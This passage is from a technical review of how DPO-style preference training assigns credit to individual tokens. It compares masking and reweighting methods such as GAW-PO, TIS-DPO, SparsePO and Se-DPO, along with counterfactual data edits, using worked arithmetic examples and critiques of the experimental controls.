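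However, Bounded-DPO removes the cancellation that minimal edits rely on. At the first step, the rejected answer's gradient has half the weight of the chosen one's, so training reinforces the shared prefix. In the example with squared lengths of 4 and 9, both answers would at first become more likely, the chosen one by 1.5 and the rejected one by 0.5 before scaling.

The reported gains are modest. The table gives the combined score on IFEval's instructions for two sizes of Qwen2.5, and the smaller model's accuracy on GSM8K:

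| Loss | IFEval, 0.5B | IFEval, 7B | GSM8K, 0.5B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| DPO with likelihood term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

Each score comes from one training run, and IFEval has only 541 prompts, so differences of a point or two are within the noise. The training pairs came from standard datasets, so the effect on minimal edits remains untested.

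### Pairs with similar ratings

Some researchers have looked for ways to keep the data that filtering discards. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes MixDPO, which trains the model with DPO on pairs with clearly different ratings, then trains it only to imitate the chosen answers in the remaining pairs. "Margin" in the title means the difference in rating, not the quantity in the DPO loss.

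An initial test on 5,000 pairs from each of three levels of UltraFeedback confirmed that DPO works worse on pairs with similar ratings. MixDPO raised LLaMA-3-8B's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 9.4% to 14.4%, but its score on Arena-Hard fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The best results came from imitating the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5. Raising this cutoff to 1 lowered the AlpacaEval score to 6.5%, below that of plain DPO.

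Pang and colleagues suggest that small differences between nearly identical answers destabilize training, but their experiments sort pairs by rating rather than wording. The apple answers differ in one token but should have very different ratings, since one is wrong, and two essays with hardly a sentence in common can have the same rating. If a minimal edit makes an answer wrong, the pair belongs with those on which MixDPO uses DPO. If the edit leaves the answer just as good, imitating the chosen answer at least avoids penalizing a good rejected one.

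*A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) proposes using pairs that are hard for a model to tell apart as comparisons that are informative about an underlying objective, instead of training on them directly through a fixed loss. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) keeps the pairs but changes the training objective's measure of distance from the reference model.

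### When displacement is harmless

Displacement does no harm if the lost probability goes to answers that are as good as the chosen one. When the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 in Llama-3-8B, the lost probability went to other spellings of "yes". Open-ended questions have many good answers, and Razin and colleagues take DPO's success at general instruction following as a sign that displacement is often benign there. Some losses, such as APO-down, are designed to lower the probability of both answers.

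Few answers to a mathematics problem are correct, so probability lost by the chosen answer is more likely to move to a wrong one. Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement is harmful in mathematics, and they connect this to earlier reports that DPO lowers scores on mathematics benchmarks. But a solution can also lose probability because the model now words it differently. If "12 apples at 3 dollars cost 36 dollars" becomes less likely and "A dozen apples cost 36 dollars" more likely, the change is harmless. If the model instead writes "40" after "12 apples at 3 dollars cost", training has introduced an error. The chosen answer's total log-probability can fall by the same amount in both cases, so telling them apart requires sampling new answers and checking the arithmetic.

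## Masking or reweighting tokens in the loss

Developers can also leave a preference pair as it is and change how much each token counts in the loss. With a weight $w_t$ for each token, the margin becomes

$$M_w = \sum_t w^+_t\, r_t(y^+) - \sum_t w^-_t\, r_t(y^-)$$

where $r_t$ is again the implicit token reward. Plain DPO sets every weight to 1, and a hard mask sets some of them to 0. Dense DPO gives extra weight to the words an annotator corrected, and BMC, as Jiang describes it, to the tokens that differ between a repaired answer and the original. When the two answers are separate attempts, comparing the texts no longer shows which tokens matter, so a weighting method needs some other signal.

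As in dense DPO, a token in the shared prefix of a minimal pair cancels only if both copies have the same weight.

### Hard masks in Llama 3 and Ling

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical report, describes a small mask that removes header and termination tokens, the special markers that open and end a message, from the loss for both answers. When the loss included these tokens, the model sometimes repeated itself at the end of an answer or stopped abruptly. The developers hypothesize that tokens common to both answers create a conflict, because the loss has to raise and lower their probability at the same time.

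This explanation needs qualifying, because a header that follows the same prompt in both answers cancels exactly, so masking it changes nothing. The termination token doesn't cancel, because it follows different text in each answer. Suppose the model ends its answer with probability 0.9 after both the correct apple solution and the one that ends in 32. DPO pushes the logit of the termination token up by 0.1 after the correct solution and down by 0.1 after the wrong one. Stopping after "32 dollars." is not a mistake, but training makes the model more likely to keep writing there. This could explain the repetition, and the upward push could explain the abrupt endings. Besides masking, the developers added a likelihood term for the chosen answer with a weight of 0.2, partly to preserve the format.

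*Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the technical report on Ant Group's Ling models, describes a much larger mask. After two phases of ordinary preference training, the models still had trouble with formatting instructions. The Ling team added a third phase using pairs with identical reasoning but different formatting. They masked everything except the format to avoid penalizing valid reasoning just because it appeared in a rejected answer.

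The table shows accuracy on benchmarks with specific formatting requirements:

| Benchmark | Before DPO | After DPO | After format training |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AGIEval | 64.78 | 65.76 | 67.67 |
| CMATH | 94.72 | 95.26 | 95.63 |
| MATH | 78.98 | 80.16 | 80.62 |
| CN Middle School 24 | 59.41 | 70.30 | 73.27 |
| GaoKao | 51.65 | 57.14 | 63.74 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.30 | 43.41 | 44.89 |
| Minerva Math | 40.81 | 40.07 | 41.18 |

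Every score rose after the format training. The largest gain, on GaoKao, is probably only six more correct answers, because all three scores fit a test of 91 questions. The team attributes the gains to fewer formatting errors, which is consistent with training on pairs that contrast formatting.

The results don't show that the mask helped, because the table doesn't include a run on the same pairs without the mask. As with Yuan and colleagues' sparse mask, masking identical reasoning matters only after the first difference in formatting.

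### How GAW-PO sets its weights

A hard mask requires someone to know in advance which tokens matter. GAW-PO, by Dutulescu and colleagues, uses gradients to estimate this. It keeps the chosen tokens at a weight of 1 and reduces the penalty on rejected tokens whose gradients are similar to the chosen answer's.

For each rejected token, the method computes the gradient of its log-probability:

$$g^-_t = \nabla \log \pi(y^-_t \mid x, y^-_{<t})$$

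Penalizing the token moves the model in the opposite direction. If $g^-_t$ points the same way as the gradient of the chosen answer, the penalty works against learning that answer. To measure this, the method combines the gradients $g^+_i$ of the chosen tokens into one direction:

$$g^+_{\text{pair}} = \sum_i \frac{g^+_i}{2(1-p^+_i)}$$

Here $p^+_i$ is the probability the model assigns to chosen token $i$. A token the model already predicts confidently has a small gradient, so a plain sum would mostly reflect the few surprising tokens. Dividing by $2(1-p^+_i)$ corrects for this at the level of the logits.

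The method also averages these directions over the whole dataset to get $g^+_{\text{global}}$. It scores each rejected token by the larger of two inner products and turns the score into a weight:

$$s_t = \max\left(g^-_t\cdot g^+_{\text{pair}},\; g^-_t\cdot g^+_{\text{global}}\right), \qquad w_t = \sigma\left(-\frac{s_t}{\max_{t'}|s_{t'}|}\right)$$

The maximum in the denominator runs over all tokens of the same rejected answer, so the fraction lies between −1 and 1. The formula therefore only produces weights between 0.27 and 0.73, although Dutulescu and colleagues describe them as lying between 0 and 1. A token whose gradient is unrelated to the chosen direction gets a weight of 0.5. Within one answer, the heaviest penalty is at most $e$ (about 2.7) times the lightest. In effect, GAW-PO roughly halves the penalty on the whole rejected answer and then adjusts it for individual tokens.

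The apple pair in which only "36" changes to "38" shows what the rule would do to a minimal edit. As in the simplified model by Yuan and colleagues, we can treat the logits at each position as parameters that both answers share. Let "36" have a probability of 0.6 and "38" a probability of 0.3. For the final result, we can use the earlier probabilities of "30" and "32" after each number. The word "cost", in the shared prefix, has a probability of 0.9. If we leave out the dataset-wide direction and assume that no other token has a larger score, the weights are:

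| Rejected token | Score | Weight |
|---|---:|---:|
| "cost" | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| "38" | −0.55 | 0.71 |
| "30" after "38" | 0.60 | 0.27 |

The error gets the heaviest penalty, and the correct total gets the lightest. The combined push on the logit of "30" shrinks from −0.70 under plain DPO to 0.10 − 0.27 × 0.80, or about −0.12, so most of the unwanted training signal about subtraction disappears. However, the prefix terms no longer cancel. The chosen copy of "cost" has a weight of 1 and the rejected copy only 0.46, so training reinforces the word with about half its full weight. The calculation depends on the shared logits, and a real network could rank the tokens differently.

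Computing full gradients for every token would take too much compute in a model with 7 billion parameters. Dutulescu and colleagues therefore attached a small set of extra parameters, built from the main components of the model's weight matrices, and measured gradients only there. They computed the token weights once, before training, and kept them fixed. This took 63 GPU-hours, while a training run took about 40.

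### A gain of one point, then a wider gap

The experiments started from the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model after instruction tuning. The training data was about 209,000 pairs from OLMo 3's own preference dataset, limited to English, single-turn pairs with at most 2,048 tokens of text. The team trained for one epoch and tested on 11 benchmarks in mathematics, reasoning, code and question answering, with three runs for each result.

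With $\beta$ at 0.1, GAW-PO averaged 41.99, compared with 41.02 for DPO and 39.86 for the model before preference training. Nearly three quarters of the 0.97-point gain over DPO came from two benchmarks. The score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 45.45 to 49.81, and the score on LiveCodeBench rose from 21.36 to 24.78. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, GAW-PO scored 29.76, below both DPO (33.26) and the model before preference training (31.47).

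The two methods also used different learning rates, $10^{-5}$ for GAW-PO and $2 \times 10^{-6}$ for DPO, so the gain can't be credited to the weights alone. A second experiment removed this difference by training with both methods at $10^{-5}$, using seven values of $\beta$ from 0.2 down to 0.002. Dutulescu and colleagues report that the two methods behaved similarly at the higher values of $\beta$, which suggests that the learning rate accounts for part of the original gain.

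At lower values they diverged. DPO did best at a $\beta$ of about 0.02, then got worse quickly as $\beta$ fell, and lost almost all of its performance by 0.002. GAW-PO kept improving and reached its best average, 47.82, at 0.002. With such a small $\beta$, a margin of 2 requires a log-ratio difference of 1,000 nats, compared with 20 at the usual value of 0.1. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ therefore hardly shrinks, and DPO keeps lowering the probability of rejected text long after the model has stopped producing it. Dutulescu and colleagues suggest that this destroys useful behaviour that the rejected answers share with the chosen ones. If so, a weaker penalty on the tokens that carry this behaviour should protect the model, but a weaker penalty on every token might also protect it.

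### What constant and random weights show

Dutulescu and colleagues tested this with two controls at a $\beta$ of 0.002. One gave every rejected token a weight of 0.489, the average of the learned weights. The other drew each token's weight at random between 0 and 1. The table gives average scores for each type of benchmark. It also includes a variant of GAW-PO that groups the chosen gradients into two clusters and uses the two cluster averages instead of the single dataset-wide direction.

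| Benchmarks | Before training | GAW-PO | Two clusters | Constant weight | Random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Mathematics (4) | 22.96 | 30.82 | 31.51 | 30.99 | 30.97 |
| Reasoning (2) | 51.46 | 66.64 | 66.81 | 65.04 | 64.11 |
| Code (3) | 48.51 | 54.82 | 49.42 | 48.75 | 44.74 |
| Question answering (2) | 49.11 | 52.51 | 52.35 | 51.39 | 51.34 |
| All 11 | 39.86 | 47.82 | 46.60 | 45.73 | 44.46 |

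The constant weight achieved about three quarters of GAW-PO's improvement over the starting model. On the mathematics benchmarks, the constant and random weights both achieved the full improvement, so choosing which tokens to penalize made no measurable difference there, even though local mistakes in otherwise correct text are especially common in mathematics.

We can see why a constant weight helps by rewriting its update. With a weight $c$ on the rejected answer, the direction of the update is

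$$g^+ - c\,g^- = c\,(g^+ - g^-) + (1-c)\,g^+$$

where $g^+$ and $g^-$ are the ordinary gradients of the two answers' log-probabilities. With $c$ at 0.489, about half of the push on the chosen answer belongs to a normal DPO update, and the other half works like imitation. This resembles adding a likelihood term, except that the imitation part also fades as the weighted margin grows. A run with DPO and an ordinary likelihood term at the same $\beta$ would show whether the constant weight does anything more.

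Choosing tokens helped mainly in code. On HumanEval+, GAW-PO scored 75.35, the constant weight 62.40 and the random weights 53.88. This benchmark accounts for more than half of GAW-PO's average lead of 2.09 points over the constant weight. Selection may matter most for programs because a failing program can share most of its structure with a working one.

The two-cluster variant complicates this explanation. Its weights also come from gradient alignment, but it scored only 63.01 on HumanEval+, close to the score with a constant weight. With four clusters, the score went back up to 75.63. If gradient alignment reliably identified the harmful tokens in programs, such a small change in the reference direction should not lower the score by 12 points.

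The random control is also at a disadvantage because its weights vary more than GAW-PO's learned weights can. Weights drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.29, while the standard deviation of weights within GAW-PO's range can't exceed 0.23. This difference matters because random weights did worse than a constant one, so variation unrelated to the text seems to be harmful. A fairer test would shuffle the learned weights among the tokens of each rejected answer, which would preserve their average and spread and remove only the match between weights and tokens.

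### Weights from two contrasting models

Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *TIS-DPO*, estimate a token's importance with two additional models, one that prefers good answers ($\pi^+$) and one that prefers bad answers ($\pi^-$). Let $d_t$ be the token's log-probability under $\pi^+$ minus its log-probability under $\pi^-$. The weight is

$$w_t = \exp\left(\mu\,\text{clamp}(d_t,\,-0.5,\,1.5)\right)$$

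with $\mu = 1$ for the chosen answer and $\mu = -1$ for the rejected one. The clamp replaces values outside the two limits with the nearest limit. Chosen tokens can therefore have weights from 0.61 to 4.48, and rejected tokens from 0.22 to 1.65.

The team tried three ways of building the contrasting models: giving one model opposite instructions, training one model to imitate the chosen answers and another to imitate the rejected ones, and training one model with DPO and another with DPO on swapped labels. The DPO version worked best. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, an automatic classifier judged 96.7% of LLaMA2-7B's answers safe with this version, compared with 74.4% for plain DPO. The version with opposite instructions reached 75.9%. Three epochs of plain DPO, which used about as much computation as the full method, reached 79.8%.

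Liu and colleagues also tried random and equal weights. With every weight set to 1, the share of safe answers was 74.9%, about the same as with plain DPO. With random weights it was 21%. But they drew the random weights between −0.5 and 1.5, the limits of the clamp. If the draws were uniform, about a quarter of the weights were negative, which reverses the training signal for those tokens and may explain the drop to 21%.

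Equal weights are also an incomplete control, because the formula allows much larger weights in the chosen answer than in the rejected one. The learned weights can therefore change the balance between the two answers as well as between tokens. A control could separate these effects by using one constant weight for chosen answers and another for rejected answers, each equal to the average learned weight for that type of answer.

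Some direct evidence suggests that relevant words get higher weights. The words GPT-4 picked as making an answer harmless ranked on average at the 88th percentile of the estimated weights. The weights also tend to rise towards the end of long answers, in both chosen and rejected text, so position affects them too.

On a minimal pair, the formula would keep the shared prefix in the loss. If $\pi^+$ gives a prefix token a slightly higher probability than $\pi^-$ does, with a log-ratio of 0.2, the token has a weight of 1.22 in the chosen answer and 0.82 in the rejected one. Training then reinforces the token with a net weight of 0.40. If the log-ratio is −0.2, training suppresses the token just as strongly.

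### Weights from the model's own predictions

Another approach looks for tokens that strongly affect what the model predicts. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Importance Guided Direct Preference Optimization*, take the model's highest logit at the final step of an answer and measure how sensitive it is to each earlier token. In their method, TI-DPO, the weight is

$$w_t = \lambda\,\frac{I_t}{\sum_j I_j} + (1-\lambda)\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{t-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^2\right)$$

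where $I_t$ is the size of the logit's gradient with respect to the input vector of token $t$. The second term is a bell curve centred on the middle of the answer, with $\mu = (T-1)/2$ and $\sigma = T/4$. It is meant to offset the tendency of language models to neglect the middle of a text.

Neither term depends on which answer people preferred. In the apple solution, the final step predicts the full stop after "30 dollars", and the number "36" probably has little influence on that prediction. The bell curve gives "36" more than twice as much weight as "30", but only because "36" is closer to the middle. A second loss term pulls newly generated text towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one. Yang and colleagues report an average score of 62.3 for the full method, the highest in their comparison. When Dutulescu and colleagues trained OLMo 3 with TI-DPO's weights but without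 the second loss term, the average was 40.91, slightly below plain DPO's 41.02.

Christopoulou, Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *SparsePO*, let the model learn the weights during preference training. A small network reads the reference model's internal state at each token and produces

$$m_t = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_l v_l\,\text{ReLU}\left(h^{(l)}_t\cdot u^{(l)} + b^{(l)}\right)\right)$$

where $h^{(l)}_t$ is the state in layer $l$, and $u^{(l)}$, $b^{(l)}$ and $v_l$ are learned. The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0, so some tokens drop out of the loss completely. One mask applies to the token rewards. The same mask or a second one applies to a penalty on each token's divergence from the reference model.

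Christopoulou and colleagues studied the masks by training GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. At first, about 80% of the tokens had a reward weight of zero. This share later fell to as little as 20% in some runs, so the mask did not narrow to a few sentiment words. They suggest that training first picks out the most informative tokens and then adds others. Expanding the mask can also lower the loss without changing the language model, because larger weights on tokens that already favour the chosen answer widen the weighted margin. Across several tasks, they report gains of up to 2 percentage points over other preference methods on reasoning benchmarks.

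The learned mask depends only on the text so far, so it is the same for both copies of the prefix in a minimal pair and would preserve the cancellation. A simpler version averages the reference model's activations and does not guarantee cancellation, because it standardizes them over the whole answer and a change in the suffix can therefore alter the weights in the prefix.

Matching tokens between the two answers is a more direct way to find shared content. Dutulescu and colleagues describe one such method, AAO, which compares tokens by their input vectors and gives less weight to those with a close match in the other answer. These vectors ignore context, so a wrong number counts as shared content if the same number appears anywhere in the chosen answer. AAO averaged 40.52 in their comparison, half a point below DPO.

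### Combining weights with minimal edits

Ling's formatting pairs come closest to combining token weights with minimal edits, since the reasoning in both answers is identical. The pairs in the other experiments can differ more in unrelated ways. For the film reviews, Christopoulou and colleagues sampled two separate continuations of the same opening. In the examples from GAW-PO's training data, the rejected answers differ from the chosen ones in layout and wording as well as content.

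For Llama 3, annotators could edit the answer they preferred, which produced a ranking of edited, chosen and rejected answers. The edited and chosen versions could be close to minimal pairs, but for DPO the developers kept only pairs with a clear difference in quality and discarded similar responses. For tool use, annotators could also edit one of two messages if both had major problems.

On a minimal pair, comparing the texts already shows where the answers differ, so a learned weight is only useful if it separates the mistake from its consequences. In the apple answer that ends in 32, a comparison marks both "38" and "32", although the subtraction is correct. With the same probabilities and shared logits as before, GAW-PO's scores are −0.55 for "38" and −0.15 for "32". If −0.55 is the largest score in absolute terms, the weights are 0.73 and 0.57. The rule penalizes the multiplication error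 more than the subtraction because the model already assigns a high probability to "32" after "38". Researchers could test whether this improves learning by comparing training runs on such pairs that use GAW-PO's weights, the same weights shuffled, or a mask that keeps only the changed tokens.

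## Checking where the credit went

Another way to study credit is to train with plain DPO, leaving every token weight at 1, and then check which tokens gained or lost reward. Rafailov and colleagues did this in 2024, in the paper that derived DPO at the token level. They trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on human comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. Then they took a correct summary of a new post, wrote errors into it, and computed the implicit reward of every token in both versions.

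In the main example from Rafailov and colleagues, someone gave a salary range of 38,000 to 45,000 dollars in an interview, was offered 38,000, and wonders whether to negotiate. The damaged summary changes the offer to "250k" and the "entry level position" to a "management position". A figure shows both summaries with each token shaded by its reward. The researchers report that the errors stood out and that the other tokens kept similar values. In two further examples, the planted errors were "busted knee" and "iPhone". The model gave the correct summary the higher total reward in all three pairs.

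Only the test pairs were minimal edits. The model had trained on ordinary summaries, so if the result holds generally, DPO can find faulty words without edited training data.

### How a verdict on the whole answer reaches one token

The theory behind the test treats writing as a series of decisions. The state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the text before token $t$, and the action is the choice of that token. Let $\rho_t$ be the true reward for token $t$, which may be zero everywhere except at the end of the answer. The value $V(s)$ is the reward that the model can still expect from a state, allowing for the cost of departing from the reference model:

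$$V(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, \exp\left(\frac{\rho(s,a) + V(s')}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $s'$ is the state after adding token $a$, and $V$ is zero once the answer has ended. For a model that makes the best possible trade-off between reward and distance from the reference, the implicit token reward is

$$r_t = \rho_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

DPO's implicit reward for a token combines the token's own reward with the change in value, which is the future reward the model can expect. When we add these implicit rewards over an answer, the intermediate values cancel and leave the total reward minus the value at the prompt. Both answers start from the same prompt, so that value drops out of the margin between them, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss.

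Suppose a grader looks only at the total in the apple problem and gives 1 for "30" and 0 for anything else. Let the value be 0.7 before the product, 0.9 after "36" and 0.1 after "38". If we ignore the tokens in between, the implicit rewards are:

| Answer | Product | Total | Sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 36, then 30 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.3 |
| 38, then 32 | −0.6 | −0.1 | −0.7 |
| 38, then 30 | −0.6 | +0.9 | +0.3 |

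The grader doesn't check the product, but most of the penalty in the answer that ends in 32 falls on "38", because that is where a correct total became unlikely. The credits in the answer that recovers to 30 have the same sum as those in the correct answer, because this grader scores both the same.

We cannot tell from preferences alone where a reward was originally earned. Rafailov and colleagues treat two reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ for some function $\Phi$ of the state. A grader who deducts a point at "38" and one who deducts it at the end can therefore produce the same preferences and the same optimal model. DPO's token rewards are one of many equivalent ways to assign the credit, although a meaningful one.

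They also prove that DPO can represent any token-level reward function up to this equivalence, but this doesn't guarantee that a trained model will learn the right one. The formula describes an optimal model, and Rafailov and colleagues note that the training data determines how close a real model comes to it.

### What three damaged summaries can establish

The examples show that a model trained on verdicts about whole summaries can assign unusual rewards to the incorrect words. Rafailov and colleagues also report that "management position" stood out even though it came after another error, and they take this as a promising sign that the model can combine lessons from different training examples. But three examples cannot show how often this happens, and the researchers call the result qualitative and ask for a larger study.

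The figure's description also leaves some doubt about what the shading means. Darker tokens have higher rewards, and an error should have a low reward. The damaged summaries did receive lower total rewards, but neither the caption nor the discussion gives the sign or size of the rewards on the wrong words.

A negative reward would not be enough to identify an error, because the reward must also stand out from an average that is itself negative. Averaged over the tokens that the reference model would write, the implicit reward in any state equals $-\beta$ times the KL divergence of the trained model from the reference, so it is negative wherever training has changed the model's predictions. For example, if training changes the probabilities of two tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1, the average log-ratio is −0.51 nats.

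Unlikely words can also stand out because a tiny change in their probability can be a large change in log-probability. Suppose the reference model gives "38" a probability of 0.6 and "250" a probability of 0.0001. Raising the first to 0.7 changes its log-probability by 0.15 nats, while lowering the second to 0.00001 changes it by 2.3 nats. The change at "250" looks 15 times as large, although the model would almost never have written "250".

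A harder test would use a plausible error, such as "41k", since the post also mentions an industry average of 41,000 dollars. A control could replace "38k" with an unusual but correct wording, such as "thirty-eight grand". If the unusual wording is shaded as strongly as the error, the shading may reflect surprise more than inaccuracy.

### Credit that changes during training

Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026), in *Se-DPO*, tracked how token rewards changed during training. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with plain DPO on 2,000 UltraFeedback samples and measured token rewards on 200 samples at 15 checkpoints. They ranked tokens by the absolute value of the implicit reward. The ranking gradually approached its final order, but the top tokens from early and late in training overlapped by only 56%.

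In a separate run with their own method, they tracked the weight, or credit, that each token received. Its rank correlation with the final checkpoint rose from 0.493 to 1.0, though the 1.0 is automatic because it compares the last checkpoint with itself. The top fifth of tokens by weight early in the run overlapped with the final top fifth by 33.6%. Two random fifths would overlap by 20% on average, so the early ranking was a poor guide to which tokens would matter most at the end.

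Earlier researchers found that DPO can give large rewards to punctuation and line breaks. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this noise is limited to early training and is not an inherent flaw. However, the ranking of tokens by reward will stabilize once the model stops changing, even if the wrong tokens rank highest. In the samples Zhao and colleagues examined, variable names in code tended to receive more credit than comment markers, which is encouraging. A stronger check would compare the final ranking with errors that people had marked.

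Their method, Se-DPO, feeds the rewards back into training. Each token reward in the margin is multiplied by

$$c_t = \frac{f(|r_t|,\, H_t)}{\text{average of } f \text{ over the answer}}$$

where $H_t$ is the entropy of the reference model's prediction, which is high when many tokens are plausible, and $f$ is a tiny network that trains alongside the language model. The formula follows from a result about noisy measurements. If a token's true reward is $r_t^*$ and its noise has variance $\sigma_t^2$, the least noisy margin for a given amount of signal uses credits proportional to $|r_t^*|/\sigma_t^2$. A token with four times the noise variance of another and the same reward should therefore get a quarter of the credit. Zhao and colleagues use entropy as a stand-in for noise because its rank correlation with the variance of a token's reward across later checkpoints was 0.86.

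Se-DPO therefore tends to reinforce changes that have already begun. If the reward on "38" grows and $f$ assigns it more credit, the next updates at that position become larger, whether the model is learning to multiply or to avoid a particular number. Se-DPO also disturbs the cancellation in a minimal pair. Both copies of a prefix token have the same reward and entropy, but the averages in the denominator can differ between the answers, which gives the two copies different weights.

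The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with training pairs that the reward model ArmoRM had ranked. Static-Credit fixes the credits early in training, and TGDPO takes them from a separate teacher model. The first three columns are win rates in percent, and MT-Bench is an average rating:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DPO | 40.8 | 38.2 | 36.2 | 8.2 |
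| Static-Credit | 41.2 | – | 38.3 | 8.1 |
| TGDPO | 42.5 | 40.1 | 40.5 | 7.9 |
| Se-DPO | 50.6 | 47.4 | 43.3 | 6.9 |

Zhao and colleagues regard the gap between Static-Credit and Se-DPO as direct support for letting credit evolve during training. But Static-Credit takes its values from the end of a short warmup, about 4% of the way through training, when the model has barely changed and the rewards are at their noisiest. Credits from a finished run would make a fairer fixed baseline. Shuffling the credits among tokens would test whether it matters which token gets which credit, a control that GAW-PO also lacked.

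The drop in the MT-Bench score is harder to reconcile with better credit assignment. With pairs ranked by another model, PairRM, the score fell from 8.0 to 7.4. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low average to reasoning, coding and mathematics, where Se-DPO scored 4.5, 4.6 and 3.9, compared with 9.6 for writing. One wrong token is most likely to spoil an answer in these areas, so accurate credit should help most there.

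### A large reward marks a change

A large implicit reward on "36" means that training made "36" much more likely at that point in the text. The reward could be equally large if the model had learned to multiply, memorized the answer, or come to prefer smaller numbers after the word "cost". BMC's higher rewards for the words "descending order" are ambiguous in the same way.

An important token can have a small reward, because token rewards leave out what the model learned before preference training. If the reference model already gives "36" a probability of 0.95, training can raise its log-probability by at most about 0.05 nats, even though the whole answer depends on that number.

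To find the reason for a change, researchers have to vary the error, its wording or its context and observe what the model does.

### Errors of a new kind

Classifiers are easier to test this way because each new example has a known label. For *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, crowd workers edited 2,500 film reviews to reverse their sentiment. They had to keep each review coherent and avoid unnecessary changes. One editor changed "worst" to "wildest" and raised a rating from 3 stars to 8. When two people edited the same review, the positions they changed overlapped by only about 25%, so there was usually more than one way to reverse a review's sentiment.

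The table compares classifiers trained on 3,400 original reviews with classifiers trained on equal numbers of original and edited reviews. The SVM is a linear classifier based on word counts, the Bi-LSTM is a small neural network, and BERT is a larger network with prior training on text. Each cell gives accuracy on original reviews, then on edited ones:

| Training reviews | SVM | Bi-LSTM | BERT |
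|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original only | 85.1 / 54.3 | 80.4 / 59.6 | 90.2 / 86.1 |
| Original and edited | 83.7 / 87.3 | 81.5 / 92.0 | 88.5 / 95.1 |

The linear classifier had treated "romantic" as a sign of a good review and "horror" as a sign of a bad one. The editors left such words alone, so the words appeared equally in positive and negative versions and stopped predicting the label. The accuracy on edited reviews is weak evidence of localization, since the same pool of editors produced the training data. Results on other kinds of text are stronger evidence. BERT's accuracy rose from 80.0% to 85.1% on Amazon reviews, from 79.3% to 82.9% on Twitter posts and from 85.3% to 89.4% on Yelp reviews.

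The cancellation that removed "horror" can also remove useful features, as Joshi and He show in their linear model. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and suppose the average of $x\,y$ for some feature $x$ is $\mu$ in the original examples. An edit that leaves $x$ alone but reverses the label makes this average $-\mu$ in the edited copies. Over the combined data, the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\mu + \tfrac{1}{2}(-\mu) = 0$$

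and the classifier gives the feature no weight. The calculation is the same for a word that never mattered and for a reliable one that the editor happened not to change.

The shared prefix of a DPO pair also cancels regardless of what it contains, but the effect is milder. A classifier fitted to balanced data never learns the feature, whereas a language model already has abilities from earlier training. DPO neither directly reinforces nor directly penalizes these abilities in the prefix.

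Joshi and He also measured how much a variety of edits helps. They kept the training set at 1,400 examples, added one type of edit at a time, and tested on MNLI, a separate inference dataset. Accuracy rose as the number of types increased. But the benefit depended on the size of the data and the model. With more than about 2,000 examples, classifiers trained on unedited data did better than those trained on edited data. Edited data raised BERT's accuracy on MNLI only from 59.7% to 60.2%, and it lowered the accuracy of RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained network, from 73.8% to 70.0%.

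Larger edits may provide some of this variety. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) generated looser rewrites that still resembled the original document. For sentiment classification, training on these rewrites worked better than training on human edits in some settings.

RISE only partly tests whether learning to avoid one type of error helps a model avoid another when it writes its own text. The number of errors outside the five injected types rose, but each training run mixed several types, so the results could not isolate the effect of one type on another.

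### The same word where it is correct

In the apple pair, training lowers the probability of "38". Suppose we then prompt the model for the cost of 19 apples at 2 dollars each, with 8 dollars off. Here 38 is the correct product, and the total is still 30. If training has taught the model to multiply, "38" should stay likely or become more likely after "19 apples at 2 dollars cost". If training has only made the model avoid "38", its probability should fall here too.

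Joshi and He ran a test of this kind on classifiers. Editors often create a contradiction by adding a negation, and words such as "not" were even more closely tied to contradictions in the edited data than in the original. Joshi and He then tested the classifiers on examples that contain a negation but are not contradictions. In one set, every hypothesis ended with the irrelevant phrase "and false is not true". Classifiers trained on edited data scored 49.6% on this set, compared with 57.5% for those trained on original data. On natural examples from MNLI, the scores were 55.7% and 63.3%. The edits had made the classifiers rely more on the negation word itself.

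*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* uses a related idea for training. Its method, Crome, trains a separate reward model, which only scores answers. A language model first lists the attributes that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then improves or damages an answer along one of them. The original and edited answers form an ordinary preference pair. Crome also places the same two answers under an unrelated question and labels them a tie, which trains the reward model to predict a preference of about 50%.

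The ties target the side effects of an edit. For example, an edit that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. When both answers are paired with an unrelated question, the extra clarity no longer matters but the extra length remains, so the tie teaches the reward model not to reward length. The researchers therefore don't have to know in advance which irrelevant features might cause problems, or edit those features directly.

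In the apple example, an unrelated question about the weather would teach a reward model that "36" is not always better than "38". However, the model could still score smaller numbers higher whenever the question is about prices. The 19-apple problem would rule this out, because its chosen answer contains "38" and its rejected answer contains "36".

Crome improved average accuracy on RewardBench, a test of how well reward models rank answers, by up to 5.4% over standard baselines. The gains reached 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. These results support the recipe as a whole, which also filters the new pairs to keep those that are difficult for a baseline reward model or that it gets wrong. Because the test measures ranking in general, the results don't show whether a word that was wrong in training gets a fair score where it is right.

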